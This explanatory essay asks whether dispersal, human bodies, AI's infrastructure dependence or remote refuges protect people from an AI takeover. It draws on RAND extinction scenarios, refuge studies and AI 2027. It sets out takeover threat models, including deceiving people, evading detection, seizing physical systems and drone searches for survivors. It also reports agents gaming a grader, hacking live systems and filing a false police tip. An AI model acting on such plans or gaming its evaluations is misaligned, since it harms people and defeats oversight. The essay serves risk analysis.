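# Does physical distance or isolation give humans a durable advantage over advanced AI?

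## What does it mean to say that distance or a body protects people from AI?

Some researchers and philosophers think AI systems could one day gain lasting control over human affairs, which the field calls a takeover whether or not people die. They worry mainly about misaligned AI, whose goals conflict with what people want. The prospect of superintelligence, an AI much better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, adds to the worry. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) cites a survey of 2,778 published AI researchers. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 percent of them gave at least a 10 percent probability to advanced AI causing human extinction or something equally bad.

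A common reply to worries about advanced AI is that people live almost everywhere on the planet, have hands, and run the power stations, while an AI is a program in a building somewhere. This reply combines at least four claims, which rest on different facts, and one could be false while the others are true.

### Four claims

The claim about dispersal is that there are too many humans, living in too many places, for any attacker to kill them all. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND research institute, summarized it as people being "too adaptable, too plentiful and too dispersed". His team set out to test this claim and judged extinction very hard to bring about but possible. *Wouldn’t AI takeover leave survivors?* quotes a participant in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest, who thought this was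 perhaps the most common argument made there against extinction by AI.

The claim about bodies is that people can do physical work that machines cannot, such as splicing a cable in the rain or climbing into a turbine housing. On this view, AI is software and needs human help with anything outside a computer. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists "AI has no body" and "AI is just software" among the objections to the idea that AI could end humanity.

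The claim about dependence is that AI runs on infrastructure that people build and maintain, so an AI that harmed people would harm itself, and people could cut it off. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) traces this idea to Samuel Butler, who suggested in 1863 that machines would treat humans kindly because they could not exist without them. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree about how long the dependence will last. Cotra expects AI to become self-sufficient fairly soon, meaning that it could maintain and multiply itself if every human died, while Lee thinks that might never happen.

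The claim about escape is that people could move out of reach, into remote country or off the planet altogether.

### What an AI system physically is

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT and Claude is a large file of numbers called weights. Training sets their values. Anyone who has the file can copy it. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

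A model's weights do nothing while they sit in a file on a drive. To produce even one word of an answer, chips must turn the user's text into numbers and repeatedly multiply them by the weights. A large model needs several specialized chips working together, and companies install these chips by the thousand in data centers. Nearly all the electricity that enters a data center leaves it as heat, so the building needs cooling as well as power, and it needs network links to carry requests in and answers out. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out in *AI Survival Stories* that the chips are also scarce and extremely hard to make. Much of the disagreement over the human advantage starts from the fact that the weights can be sent anywhere in minutes or hours but can run only where somebody has installed heavy, hot and expensive equipment.

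One set of weights can run as many copies at once. Lo and Zhao mention that OpenAI reported running roughly 10,000 AI agents at once in September 2026 on a famous mathematical problem about fluid flow. An agent is a model that works in a loop in which it writes a command, a computer runs it, and the result goes back to the model, which writes the next command. But copies that share weights and infrastructure can fail together, so having many agents does not mean having many independent survivors.

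AI agents today act on the world mostly through network connections, and not always as their makers intend. On July 18, 2026, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide after being told to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Lo and Zhao describe a larger case from the same year, in which about 1,200 agents in an OpenAI capability test spent much of their effort trying to work out how the grading system scored them, to trick it or to interfere with it. About 700 of these agents also helped break into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In both cases, what the agents could do depended on whether the system at the other end of the connection would accept their messages, not on how far away it was.

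A false tip is still very far from a takeover. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites this year's International AI Safety Report, which judged that current systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. They would have to become much better at planning over long periods without help, hiding what they do and evading oversight, getting access to real-world systems, and resisting shutdown. That judgment dates from February, before the police tip, but neither incident shows agents keeping control once people noticed.

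### Survival, independence and leverage

"Protects" can mean three things. Survival means enough people stay alive to carry on the species. Independence means a group can live and govern itself without relying on AI or being controlled by it. Leverage means people can refuse or stop an AI because it needs something they supply.

Cappelen and colleagues describe a future in which people survive without independence or leverage. AI systems seize control of the Earth and leave humanity to live, within limits, in a kind of wildlife refuge. The people there lack independence because the AI systems set the limits, and they lack leverage because nothing outside the refuge depends on their work. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* makes the more general point that a takeover by misaligned AI would disempower humanity even if it left humanity alive.

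People can also have leverage over an AI without being independent of it. The technicians at a power plant that feeds a data center may live under close surveillance and depend on AI for their food deliveries, and still be able to switch the plant off. A fishing village on a remote island may govern and feed itself but have no way to cut an AI's power. People who move out of an AI's reach therefore usually lose access to its power supply.

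An advantage is durable if it remains as AI becomes more capable and gains more machines. A robot's clumsiness protects people only until engineers build a better robot, and a chip shortage protects them only until new factories open. These limits might give people valuable years, but they aren't durable.

Lo and Zhao use a mathematical model to examine whether AI's dependence on humans gives people durable protection. In their model, families of AI systems that share weights can spend resources on helping humans or on copying themselves. Occasionally a shared failure strikes a whole family, and humans choose which systems to restore. Helping people therefore works as insurance, and natural selection can favor it even though it slows copying in normal times. If restoration is the only thing humans provide, this holds only when people can tell helpful systems from selfish ones accurately enough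 and the AI's ability to restore itself stays below a certain level relative to human capacity. Above that level, selection favors no helpfulness, even if people judge perfectly. The protection can also weaken without any advance in technology, because a growing AI population spreads a limited supply of human help over more copies.

One result is more favorable to Butler's view. In the model, if AI systems cannot restore themselves at all, AI declines as the human population shrinks and never drives human numbers to zero. These results are all theoretical. The modeled systems do not plan, and nobody has measured the real thresholds. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that AI's current dependence on humans is permanent.

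### Hazards that search and hazards that do not

Most of the evidence that humans are hard to wipe out comes from hazards that do not target people. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report an estimate, based on the long survival of the genus *Homo*, that natural hazards carry an extinction risk below 1 in 870,000 per year. They also put the chance that an asteroid more than a kilometer across will strike in the coming century at about 1 in 120,000, now that astronomers have mapped the orbits of 95 percent of such objects. These figures provide very little evidence about the risk from an opponent, which, unlike an asteroid, can respond to what people do to protect themselves.

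Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, supply a way to think about the difference. They write the probability of extinction from a given risk as a product:

p = c × g × e

Here c is the chance that the risk causes a catastrophe, g the chance that the catastrophe becomes global, and e the chance that a global catastrophe ends the species. Scattered settlement mainly lowers e, because some people live cut off from outside contact for months at a time or store several years of food, and a few survivors might rebuild. Halving e halves the total risk of extinction, whatever the values of c and g.

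The size of e depends on how a hazard reaches the last survivors. It may be present everywhere people could be, like the radiation from a nearby gamma-ray burst, which Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call a ubiquity risk. People may carry it with them, as they carry an infection. It may ruin the conditions for life, as when dust from an asteroid impact stops crops from growing for years. A hazard that does none of these is extremely unlikely to reach everyone unless somebody is trying to reach everyone. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call this last case agency risk, and their example is an AI agent that kills humans to stop them from interfering with its objectives. Such an agent can anticipate survival plans and respond to them, for example by using maps to find the remote islands where survivors might go. For a capable agent with that aim, e might be close to 1, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues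 warn that a probability near 1 may be much harder to halve than a small one.

Geographical studies of safety therefore apply only partly to AI. *No Place to Hide?* compares places by how well they would withstand nuclear war, asteroids and comets, large eruptions, cyberattacks, electromagnetic pulses, solar storms and pandemics, and finds that isolation often helps. People start some of these disasters on purpose, but once begun, none of them involves tracking down the people it missed.

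An opponent can also wait, which makes hiding less reliable. The Existential Risk Observatory argues in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that an AI which had already taken control would be in no hurry, since humans would probably never win control back. Suppose a refuge has a constant 1 percent chance of being discovered each decade. Its chance of staying hidden is about 97 percent over thirty years but about 37 percent over a thousand years.

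Whether an AI would search for people is a separate question from whether it could, and *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* allows that an AI might not go out of its way to target remote populations. But mass death doesn't require an AI to seek people out. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) first divides scenarios in which all or almost all humans die by whether the deaths resulted from an intent to kill. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins mention a case that belongs in the group without intent, in which a highly capable AI alters the Earth's environment on a large scale and is indifferent to whether people survive. As with the asteroid, distance would then protect people only where the damage didn't spread.

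### Where distance fits among the survival stories

Cappelen and colleagues sort the ways humanity might survive AI into four "survival stories". In a technical plateau, scientific barriers keep AI from ever becoming extremely powerful. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research that would make AI that powerful. In alignment, extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying people. In oversight, people can reliably detect and disable any system with destructive goals.

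They treat the stories as layers of protection, so destruction requires all four to fail. If each layer has a 50 percent chance of holding once the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 0.5 to the fourth power, or 6.25 percent. If each layer's chance of holding is 10 percent, the chance of destruction rises to about 66 percent, and if it is 90 percent, the chance of destruction falls to 0.01 percent.

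None of the four stories has people surviving because a powerful, hostile AI that nobody has managed to switch off cannot reach them. The paper does discuss escape, to a colony on Mars or on spaceships forever in flight, but classifies it under alignment, because more room means less competition for resources and AI systems may therefore be content to leave people some region of space. The colonists would then survive because the AI had no interest in them, and distance would only make that lack of interest more likely. One variant fits badly under alignment. The paper describes planets that suit humans but make machines malfunction, which would protect people whatever the AI wanted.

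The claim about dependence is closest to oversight, but controlling the power switch only lets people disable a system. They must also notice in time that it needs disabling. The claims about dispersal and bodies are kinds of technical plateau. Cappelen and colleagues define extremely powerful AI as AI with the capabilities needed to threaten humanity's survival, so if no AI could ever reach a scattered species, or work without human hands, then no AI would ever count as extremely powerful. Classifying the claims this way doesn't show whether they are true.

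Cappelen and colleagues allow other survival stories to be added to the calculation. A fifth layer for distance that held one time in five would lower the 6.25 percent to 5 percent. But it would have to hold when AI was already extremely powerful, hostile and impossible for humans to disable. Bare survival would not be enough, because they count near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy as destruction, along with extinction. They add in footnotes that life in the refuge might not fully qualify as survival, and that an escape would not qualify at all if it left the human population drastically reduced for thousands of years.

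## Could an AI kill a species spread over the whole planet?

The most direct test of the claim about dispersal is a RAND report of May 2025, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon. According to Vermeer's account in Scientific American, forecasters often put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at between 0 and 10 percent. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance above 10 percent for the next decade alone. Vermeer's team doubted that such figures help anyone make policy, so they asked how an AI would cause extinction.

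The team started with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, which is a strong version of the claim about dispersal. A single convincing scenario would refute it. They took three threats that people commonly regard as existential (nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate changes to the climate) and worked out what an AI would have to do to kill everyone with each. A collapse of civilization that left survivors did not count. They examined only whether an AI could cause extinction, not whether it would try.

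### Nuclear weapons, disease and the climate

The hypothesis held up for nuclear weapons. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) describes three ways the report considers that AI might bring about nuclear war. A government could include AI in its nuclear decision-making, an AI could deceive the people with launch authority, or it could take control of the weapons without permission. The team found no plausible way for any of these to cause extinction. The nine nuclear states have a little over 12,000 warheads, roughly one for every 680,000 people, and many people live far from anything worth targeting. Vermeer adds that even strikes on the planet's most fuel-dense areas would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and that there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland.

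The team could not say whether disease is a likely extinction risk, and could not rule it out. Past plagues always left survivors, but Vermeer thinks an attacker could probably get close to complete lethality and rapid worldwide spread. The main obstacle is that communities that heard of a species-ending pandemic would isolate themselves, and the attacker would then have to reach each of them in some other way.

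The RAND team's clearest result concerned the climate. They found that ordinary warming from carbon dioxide would not cause extinction, since people could move toward the poles. But industry can make far more potent greenhouse gases that stay in the air for centuries, and enough of them would leave nowhere on Earth fit to live in. The team called this "a true extinction threat" and a potential falsification of their hypothesis, although they found it unclear how AI would bring it about. An attacker would have to produce the chemicals on a huge scale and hide both the purpose and the effects from anyone monitoring the atmosphere. Living in many places gives no protection against this threat, the strongest the team found, because the heat would reach everyone.

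The team examined each threat separately, but The Sociable quotes them acknowledging that a capable adversary might combine several, so no single one would need to kill nearly everybody. They also warned that a small population living in the ruins would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, so the risk of extinction could be high even while enough people were alive to recover.

In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory objects that nothing would confine a future AI to these three fields. It argues that the RAND team tried to predict the plans of something vastly smarter than themselves. Commenters replied that even a superhuman system would have a limited set of tools, that the critics should supply a counterexample, and that RAND had narrowed its scope on purpose.

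Each side is right about a different finding. One good example is enough to refute the hypothesis that no threat exists, so examining three fields was enough to put it in doubt, and the result about the climate stands whatever else an AI might invent. The reassuring result about nuclear weapons covers only nuclear weapons, so it doesn't limit how dangerous technologies that nobody has built yet could be. But a new weapon, like the old ones, would have to be present everywhere, travel with people, ruin the conditions for life, or search out the survivors. Better technology could make any of these easier.

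*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* starts from the conditions that would let a harmful process outpace society's ability to interrupt it, such as institutions' dependence on AI and inadequate safeguards. This approach doesn't require guessing the weapon, but the paper gives no probability. The Observatory also objects that an AI could take control without killing everyone, and could then cause extinction by any means and at any pace. Moon has since studied the loss of control itself. RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) describes a model he built with Benjamin Boudreaux of how AI could erode human agency over time.

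### Four capabilities

Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four things to wipe out humanity, and that an AI without all four would fail:

- the objective of causing human extinction
- control over key physical systems, such as chemical plants or the means to launch weapons
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to escape detection for long enough
- the ability to survive and operate without human maintainers

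The four conditions are not independent, and meeting one can make others more likely. An AI that was very good at persuasion could talk people into giving it access to physical systems, and the robots that gave it physical reach could also repair its machines. If each condition had an independent 10 percent chance of being true of some future AI, the chance of all four would be 1 in 10,000. If instead the objective had a 10 percent chance and each further capability a 50 percent chance given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be 1.25 percent, or 125 times as high. These numbers are only illustrations, since the RAND team attached no probabilities to the list. Vermeer thinks it plausible that someone could create an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps without meaning to.

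Physical control may also come sooner than the list suggests. Another RAND paper, on robotics, warns of a possible future in which millions of robots are "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". It also says that existing practices for securing such machines could reduce the danger if people applied them properly.

The goal of killing everyone could come from a person rather than the AI. Axios describes two broad paths to catastrophe that worry experts, and in one of them people turn extremely powerful AI into a weapon. The RAND report also argues that none of its scenarios could happen by accident, partly because heating the planet to that degree would require years of concealment. That argument assumes people are still watching and able to intervene, so it would not apply to an AI that already ran the factories.

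Dispersal doesn't stop an AI from acquiring any of these capabilities, but it makes the attack take longer. That delay matters most while AI needs humans to maintain it. In the RAND disease scenario, the infrastructure that AI currently runs on "would almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died, while isolated communities were still alive. An AI that depended on technicians would lose its electricity and chips before it had killed everyone. An AI that could maintain its own infrastructure could continue for as long as the attack took. Cotra and Lee's disagreement shows how uncertain it is when AI will reach that point.

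### The last hundredth of a percent

About 8.2 billion people are alive, so a disease that killed 99.99 percent of them would leave about 820,000. Vermeer thinks that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species, so an attacker would have to get the number below that. Leaving only about 4,000 people alive would mean killing 99.99995 percent of humanity. To get from 99.99 to 99.99995 percent, the attacker would have to kill about 816,000 of the 820,000 survivors, or 99.5 percent of them.

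Some of those survivors would have been lucky, but many would have lived because of where they were or how little contact they had with other people, and the same circumstances would help protect them from the next attack. A simple model with invented numbers illustrates the effect. Suppose 99.9 percent of people live in well-connected places, where each attack kills 9,999 of every 10,000. The remaining 0.1 percent, about 8.2 million people, are so isolated that each attack kills only nine in ten of them.

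| | Connected people alive | Isolated people alive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any attack | 8.19 billion | 8.2 million | 8.2 billion |
| After one attack | 819,000 | 820,000 | 1.64 million |
| After two | 82 | 82,000 | 82,000 |
| After three | 0 | 8,200 | 8,200 |
| After four | 0 | 820 | 820 |

The first attack kills 99.98 percent of humanity, but the second kills only 95 percent of the survivors, and the third only 90 percent of those still alive. Because people's exposure varies, the first two attacks leave 82,000 people. If everyone had been equally exposed to begin with, the second attack would have had the same death rate as the first, and about 330 people would have been left.

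In the model, this protection could still fail if the attacker can keep going. Each round cuts the isolated group to a tenth of its size, so four rounds bring it below a few thousand people. The species' survival depends on how many rounds the attacker can manage and whether the survivors can rebuild their numbers between rounds. The model also assumes that the attacker never improves, but a second attack designed for isolated people might kill far more than nine in ten of them. On the other hand, survivors who knew what had happened could move, hide or fight back.

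### How few people could start again?

The smallest group from which a species can recover is its minimum viable population. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the researcher Luisa Rodriguez puts it at 100 to 1,000 people for humans, provided there are enough of both sexes. A very small group loses the genetic diversity it needs to repopulate the planet. However, a population that falls below the limit doesn't necessarily die out. Rodriguez mentions that the roughly 10 million Ashkenazi Jews alive today descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. They have higher rates of several inherited diseases, but their numbers grew rapidly.

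Hunger, disease and bad weather are likely to threaten a small population before genetics does. Taking those into account, Rodriguez's best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors, even without damage to infrastructure or the climate. That is well above Vermeer's few thousand. The two estimates are compatible if Vermeer means that a few thousand people could avoid extinction and Rodriguez means that they probably wouldn't. The difference matters a lot to an attacker, because on Rodriguez's figures, killing 99.9999 percent of humanity would probably be enough, without having to hunt down the survivors.

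Rodriguez is more hopeful about 800,000 survivors, the number that a 99.99 percent lethal disease would leave. She thinks extinction would be fairly unlikely even if the catastrophe also wrecked infrastructure over wide areas and cooled the climate for some years. The survivors could live on leftover food and supplies while they learned to farm and fish. Many would not need to learn, because between one and two billion people today are probably subsistence farmers. But she also cites the Franklin expedition, whose more than 100 well-supplied explorers slowly died out in the Arctic because they did not know how to hunt there, while Inuit communities lived in the same region.

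She supports her optimism with a short calculation. Suppose that survivors live in n separate groups, each with the same chance q of dying out, and that one group's fate doesn't affect another's. The chance that every group dies out is then qⁿ. With 8 million survivors in 800 groups of 10,000, and a 99 percent chance that each group dies out, the chance of extinction is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. The same formula with groups of 1,000 shows how quickly the safety disappears as the number of survivors falls.

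| Survivors | Groups of 1,000 | Chance that all die out, if each has a 99 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 8,000 | practically zero |
| 800,000 | 800 | 0.03 percent |
| 80,000 | 80 | 45 percent |
| 8,000 | 8 | 92 percent |

By one participant's account, doubters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament relied on a similar thought, that some remote group would always be left. This is so persuasive because, under the formula, the species has good odds of surviving even with very pessimistic assumptions about each group, as long as there are hundreds of groups.

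Rodriguez's figures assume that the groups fail independently, and she warns that they understate the danger if the groups don't. Independence is a reasonable approximation for droughts and local epidemics, since a failed harvest in Peru does not cause one in Mongolia, but a poor one for an opponent that searches for people, because a method that finds one hidden village is likely to find others. If s is the chance that an attacker has a method that works on every group, the chance of extinction is s + (1 − s)qⁿ. With s at 20 percent, the risk is at least 20 percent however many groups there are. Rodriguez's post also leaves out second catastrophes, whether soon after the first or much later, which would include an AI coming back for the survivors.

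She describes the work as a first step and has two main concerns. She may have underestimated how often and how severely disasters would strike the survivors. Groups might also avoid one another for fear of infection, leaving each too small to last even though the total population was large enough. That fear would be sensible after an engineered pandemic, but the isolation that saved a village from the disease could then prevent it from recovering.

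### The argument from emus

In a 2016 talk, *Superintelligence*, on his website Idle Words, the web developer Maciej Cegłowski gave an example of dispersal protecting animals from a more intelligent opponent. In the 1930s, Australian soldiers with machine guns tried to reduce the number of emus damaging farms. The birds avoided pitched battles, broke into small groups and disappeared into the landscape. In Cegłowski's telling, the emus won. He suggested that if people with guns could not beat large flightless birds, then greater intelligence does not guarantee that an AI would beat people.

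In 1932, about 20,000 emus moved into the wheat farms around Campion in Western Australia, and in November the army sent in a small party with two Lewis guns and 10,000 rounds of ammunition. The first attempt lasted less than a week and killed between 50 and 500 birds, depending on the estimate. A second attempt did better and was killing about 100 emus a week by early December, when the army recalled the party's commander, Major Meredith. He reported 986 confirmed kills, about 5 percent of the emus, from 9,860 rounds.

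Western Australia had also paid a bounty for dead emus since 1923, and in 1934 people claimed 57,034 bounties in six months, nearly 58 times as many birds as Meredith had counted. The soldiers had failed because two guns in one district could not keep up with birds that scattered, whereas the bounty ran for years and paid people who already lived among the emus. An AI that could pay or persuade people would have a similar option. The bounties did not wipe out the emu either, but nobody was trying to. The farmers wanted to save their wheat, and fences kept other emus off the crops.

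The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) argues that repeated encounters favor the more intelligent and adaptable side. Its example is rats, which people once fought with clubs and cats, and later with traps, poison and birth control. It attributes rats' survival partly to human restraint, arguing that people could probably exterminate them if they were not worried about the side effects. No one has tested that, so the example is better evidence that methods improve than that they eventually reach every rat.

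The emus that did die out were isolated on islands. *Ancient DNA Suggests Dwarf and ‘Giant’ Emu Are Conspecific* (Heupink, Huynen and Lambert, 2011) describes small emus that lived on King Island, about 100 kilometers from the nearest coasts. English sealers settled there around the start of 1802, when an exploration survey found the woods full of the birds. The sealers trained dogs to hunt them, and one man claimed to have killed at least 300. Fires started by the settlers contributed to the loss, and the wild population was probably gone by 1805. Emus also died out on Kangaroo Island and on Tasmania, which is more than fifty times the size of King Island.

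The sealers hunted King Island's emus for food, without machine guns or any plan to exterminate them. Their advantage was that the birds had nowhere else to go and no new birds could arrive from the mainland to replace the dead. The sea had separated the island's emus from the rest for thousands of years, but it protected them only until people landed.

These cases give Cegłowski's argument some support, though for a narrower claim than his. Emus still live throughout mainland Australia because they were numerous, had an enormous range, and faced opponents with limited aims. The loss of the island populations did not endanger them, as Rodriguez's calculation would predict for groups whose fates are separate. If thousands of human communities survived, the species would be in a similar position to the mainland emus, though the people in any one refuge would be as vulnerable as the King Island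 emus, which died out.

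## Would islands, bunkers or remote country keep people safe and free?

A refuge is a place chosen or built so that a small group can survive a global catastrophe. Most writing on refuges is about nuclear war, pandemics and asteroid impacts. Little of it discusses AI, and most of what does is discouraging.

### What refuges are for

Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe*, argues that a refuge is useful only if a global catastrophe happens, the people inside survive it, and they can help civilization recover when survivors elsewhere could not. He finds that few catastrophes would meet all three conditions. A hurricane leaves so many people alive that nobody needs the refuge, while a nearby supernova could damage the environment for longer than anyone could stay inside. He classes "runaway AI" with alien invasion as overkill because such forces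 "would probably have little trouble destroying any survivors", but he doesn't argue the point further. He thinks refuges are most promising after a food crisis or a social collapse, when an organized group with food, tools and farming skills in one place might be able to rebuild when scattered survivors could not.

In *Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe* (2017), Turchin and Green see a wider use for such refuges, reasoning from asteroid impacts. Asteroids 10 kilometers across are about 30 times rarer than those 1 kilometer across, and those 100 kilometers across are about 30 times rarer again. If a refuge makes the difference only for the middle size, about 97 percent of impacts do too little damage for it to matter, 3 percent are ones it could save people from, and 0.1 percent kill everyone anyway. Turchin and Green admit that some catastrophes don't follow this pattern,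 and a hostile AI probably wouldn't, since it could keep adding force until nobody was left.

Some of the qualities that make a good refuge conflict with one another. *Isolated Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes* (Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra, 2015) calls for isolation, secrecy and self-sufficiency, but also for easy access for people who are outside when disaster strikes, a permanent population in case it strikes without warning, and enough people, seeds, tools and books to restart civilization. Its ideal refuge is completely cut off from the Earth's surface, whether underground, underwater or in space.

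An island is easier to reach than that, but people can live on it for much longer. The ideal island in Turchin and Green's *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes* (2019) lies thousands of kilometers from any large settlement and away from shipping routes. It has 100 to 1,000 inhabitants, fertile soil, its own energy, a harbor, some means of defense, and a mountain about a kilometer high in case of tsunamis. They picked fifteen islands to compare from roughly a million. One of their favorites is Kerguelen, a French archipelago in the southern Indian Ocean with a research station of about 45 people, 3,000 sheep and no airport. The round trip by ship from Réunion takes 28 days.

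A submarine is harder to find, but it wears out. Turchin and Green propose converting one of the US Navy's Ohio-class submarines, which carry 155 people and 24 missiles of 59 tons each. Removing the missiles would free 1,416 tons for supplies, enough to last the crew five years at 5 kilograms per person per day. They think a submarine can also go about five years without an overhaul in port. No submarine is known to have stayed underwater for more than about three months.

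| Refuge | How long it could last without outside help |
|---|---|
| Swiss communal bunkers | 4.5 months of food |
| Private shelters from one American company | 6 months to 5 years, according to the company |
| Converted Ohio-class submarine | About 5 years |
| Remote, fertile island | Possibly thousands of years, with skills like those of the Polynesians or Inuit |

Turchin and Green agree with Beckstead about the worst case. Their submarine paper describes malicious superintelligence as a catastrophe that is always overkill. They are more hopeful about a lesser danger, a computer virus that makes military drones, self-driving cars and household robots attack people. Such a "mutiny" would end when the machines ran out of energy and could not make replacements. Until then, people could wait in a submarine in the deep ocean or live unnoticed on an island without robots. The islands paper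 adds that a hostile AI might leave small, harmless groups in remote places alone because hunting them would take too many resources, but that this could change over time.

### When the threat can search

During the Second World War, Germany used remote islands as secret bases, and the Allies sent cruisers to Kerguelen to check whether Germans were hiding there. A search like that took a navy weeks of sailing, but aircraft make it much faster. A drone that flies at 100 kilometers an hour and sees a strip of ground one kilometer wide could cover Kerguelen's 7,000 square kilometers in about three days, and a thousand such drones could cover all the land on Earth in about two months. This estimate ignores refueling, cloud, forest and anyone underground, so a real search would take longer and miss people. But adding drones would shorten it, and an AI could repeat it every year.

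A bunker hides people from cameras, but its heat could still reveal it. A resting adult gives off about 100 watts, so 100 people give off 10 kilowatts, and lights and pumps add more. Baum and colleagues point out that an underground refuge would overheat unless this heat was carried away, for example to the surface, the surrounding rock, groundwater or a glacier. Rock and ice would spread the heat out and make it harder to notice. Records could also reveal a bunker, because builders and suppliers know where it is. The US government kept a bunker for Congress under a resort in West Virginia secret for about three decades, until a journalist exposed it in the early 1990s.

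Submarines are the hardest refuges to find because they can move and the sea hides them from cameras. But they eventually need food, spare parts and a dock. Turchin and Green suggest giving each one a "port island" with supplies and fertile land. That would help after an asteroid impact, but an opponent could watch the few suitable harbors instead of searching the ocean.

An AI that can make its own drones and electricity could also simply outlast the supplies in most refuges.

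Survivors who can feed themselves indefinitely still become easier to find if they rebuild. In a simple model with invented numbers, suppose again that the chance of discovery starts at 1 percent per decade, but that it rises in proportion to the size of the group, which begins with 500 people. If the group never grows, it has about an 87 percent chance of still being hidden after 140 years. If it grows by 2 percent a year, it will have about 8,000 members by then, but only about an even chance of having stayed hidden. After 200 years the chance is below 10 percent. Even 8,000 people are far too few to run modern industry, and on Rodriguez's estimate they might still be too few to avoid extinction.

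After an asteroid impact, people can hide first and rebuild later, because the dust eventually settles. If a hostile AI keeps searching for them, there may never be a safe time to come out. Islands suited to hiding also tend to be poor places to rebuild. Kerguelen has no large trees for building ships, so settlers who lost theirs could be stuck there permanently. Turchin and Green think New Zealand could keep technology at roughly a mid-20th-century level and resettle the world within several centuries, but a country with millions of people and many airports can't hide.

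### Would an AI bother to hunt survivors?

There is no evidence about how a hostile AI would treat survivors, only speculation. One survival guide that circulates online distinguishes four degrees of hostility:

- The AI has nothing against people but wants the atoms they are made of. The guide recommends distance, for example a good boat or land without valuable ores.
- It is hostile to selected people, such as those who might build a rival AI. The guide recommends not being one of them.
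- It is hostile to a large group, perhaps because a government ordered it to commit genocide. The guide recommends moving to a neutral country.
- It regards all humans as a threat.

To protect the species from a determined killer, a refuge would have to work in the last case, in which an AI has copied itself widely and blocked all rivals. The guide doesn't recommend hiding in that case. It predicts that the AI would soon stop seeing people as a threat, and it advises them to welcome their new ruler and adapt. Even if people survived this way, they wouldn't be independent. The prediction also gives little assurance of survival, because an AI could kill people it didn't see as a threat, just as people kill harmless ants. Survivors would be safe only if removing them took more resources than the AI gained by it, and cheaper drones would reduce the resources needed.

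AI 2027, a fictional forecast published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, has an ending in which an AI hunts survivors. A superintelligence called Consensus-1, which already runs the economy and has captured governments, comes to see people as being in its way. In mid-2030 it infects almost everyone with a dozen biological weapons, then triggers them with a chemical spray. Drones kill the remaining few, such as "preppers in bunkers, sailors on submarines". AI 2027 gives the hunt half a sentence and no argument, and compares guessing the strategy of such an AI to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. The story shows how mass production of robots would make a hunt easy, with factories making a million a month by the end of 2028, but it doesn't show that an AI would hunt people down.

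Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, doubts that the killing would be so easy. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he argues that a world with the scenario's technology would have better defenses too. Cleaner air might cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, instant warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and stronger immune defenses by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut transmission by a factor of 18, which he thinks would stop even measles from spreading. He adds that the risk of partial failure could deter a powerful AI from attacking. His argument assumes that the AI does not control local security forces, cannot disable every defense by hacking, and does not control information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves.

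Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, concedes that a real conflict would probably be messier than the one in the scenario, and that a friendly AI with enough preparation could counter any particular plan. But he asks who would build the defenses if every superintelligence were misaligned, since those systems could sabotage the work or quietly neglect it. His objection to Buterin's plan is strong in the scenario, where Buterin's three conditions have mostly failed before the attack. It is weaker if several AI developers stay close in capability and at least one has an AI it can trust.

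Buterin's proposals also give people less reason to choose a traditional refuge, because filters, sensors and trustworthy AI need electricity and skilled people. He does expect communities to be able to make far more of this technology locally in future. A well-equipped town might have a better chance against a biological attack than an isolated camp without these resources, if the attacker could reach both.

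### Losing control without dying

A refuge might keep people alive without keeping them free. Beckstead left the rise of a totalitarian regime out of his analysis, partly because he thought refuges could do little about it.

The Existential Risk Observatory's reply to RAND uses the Netherlands in May 1940 to show how little killing it can take to gain control. The country surrendered after German bombing killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or 0.01 percent of the national population of 9 million. On this view, an AI could defeat humanity without killing people in remote places, because it needs only to break the will or ability of enough others to resist.

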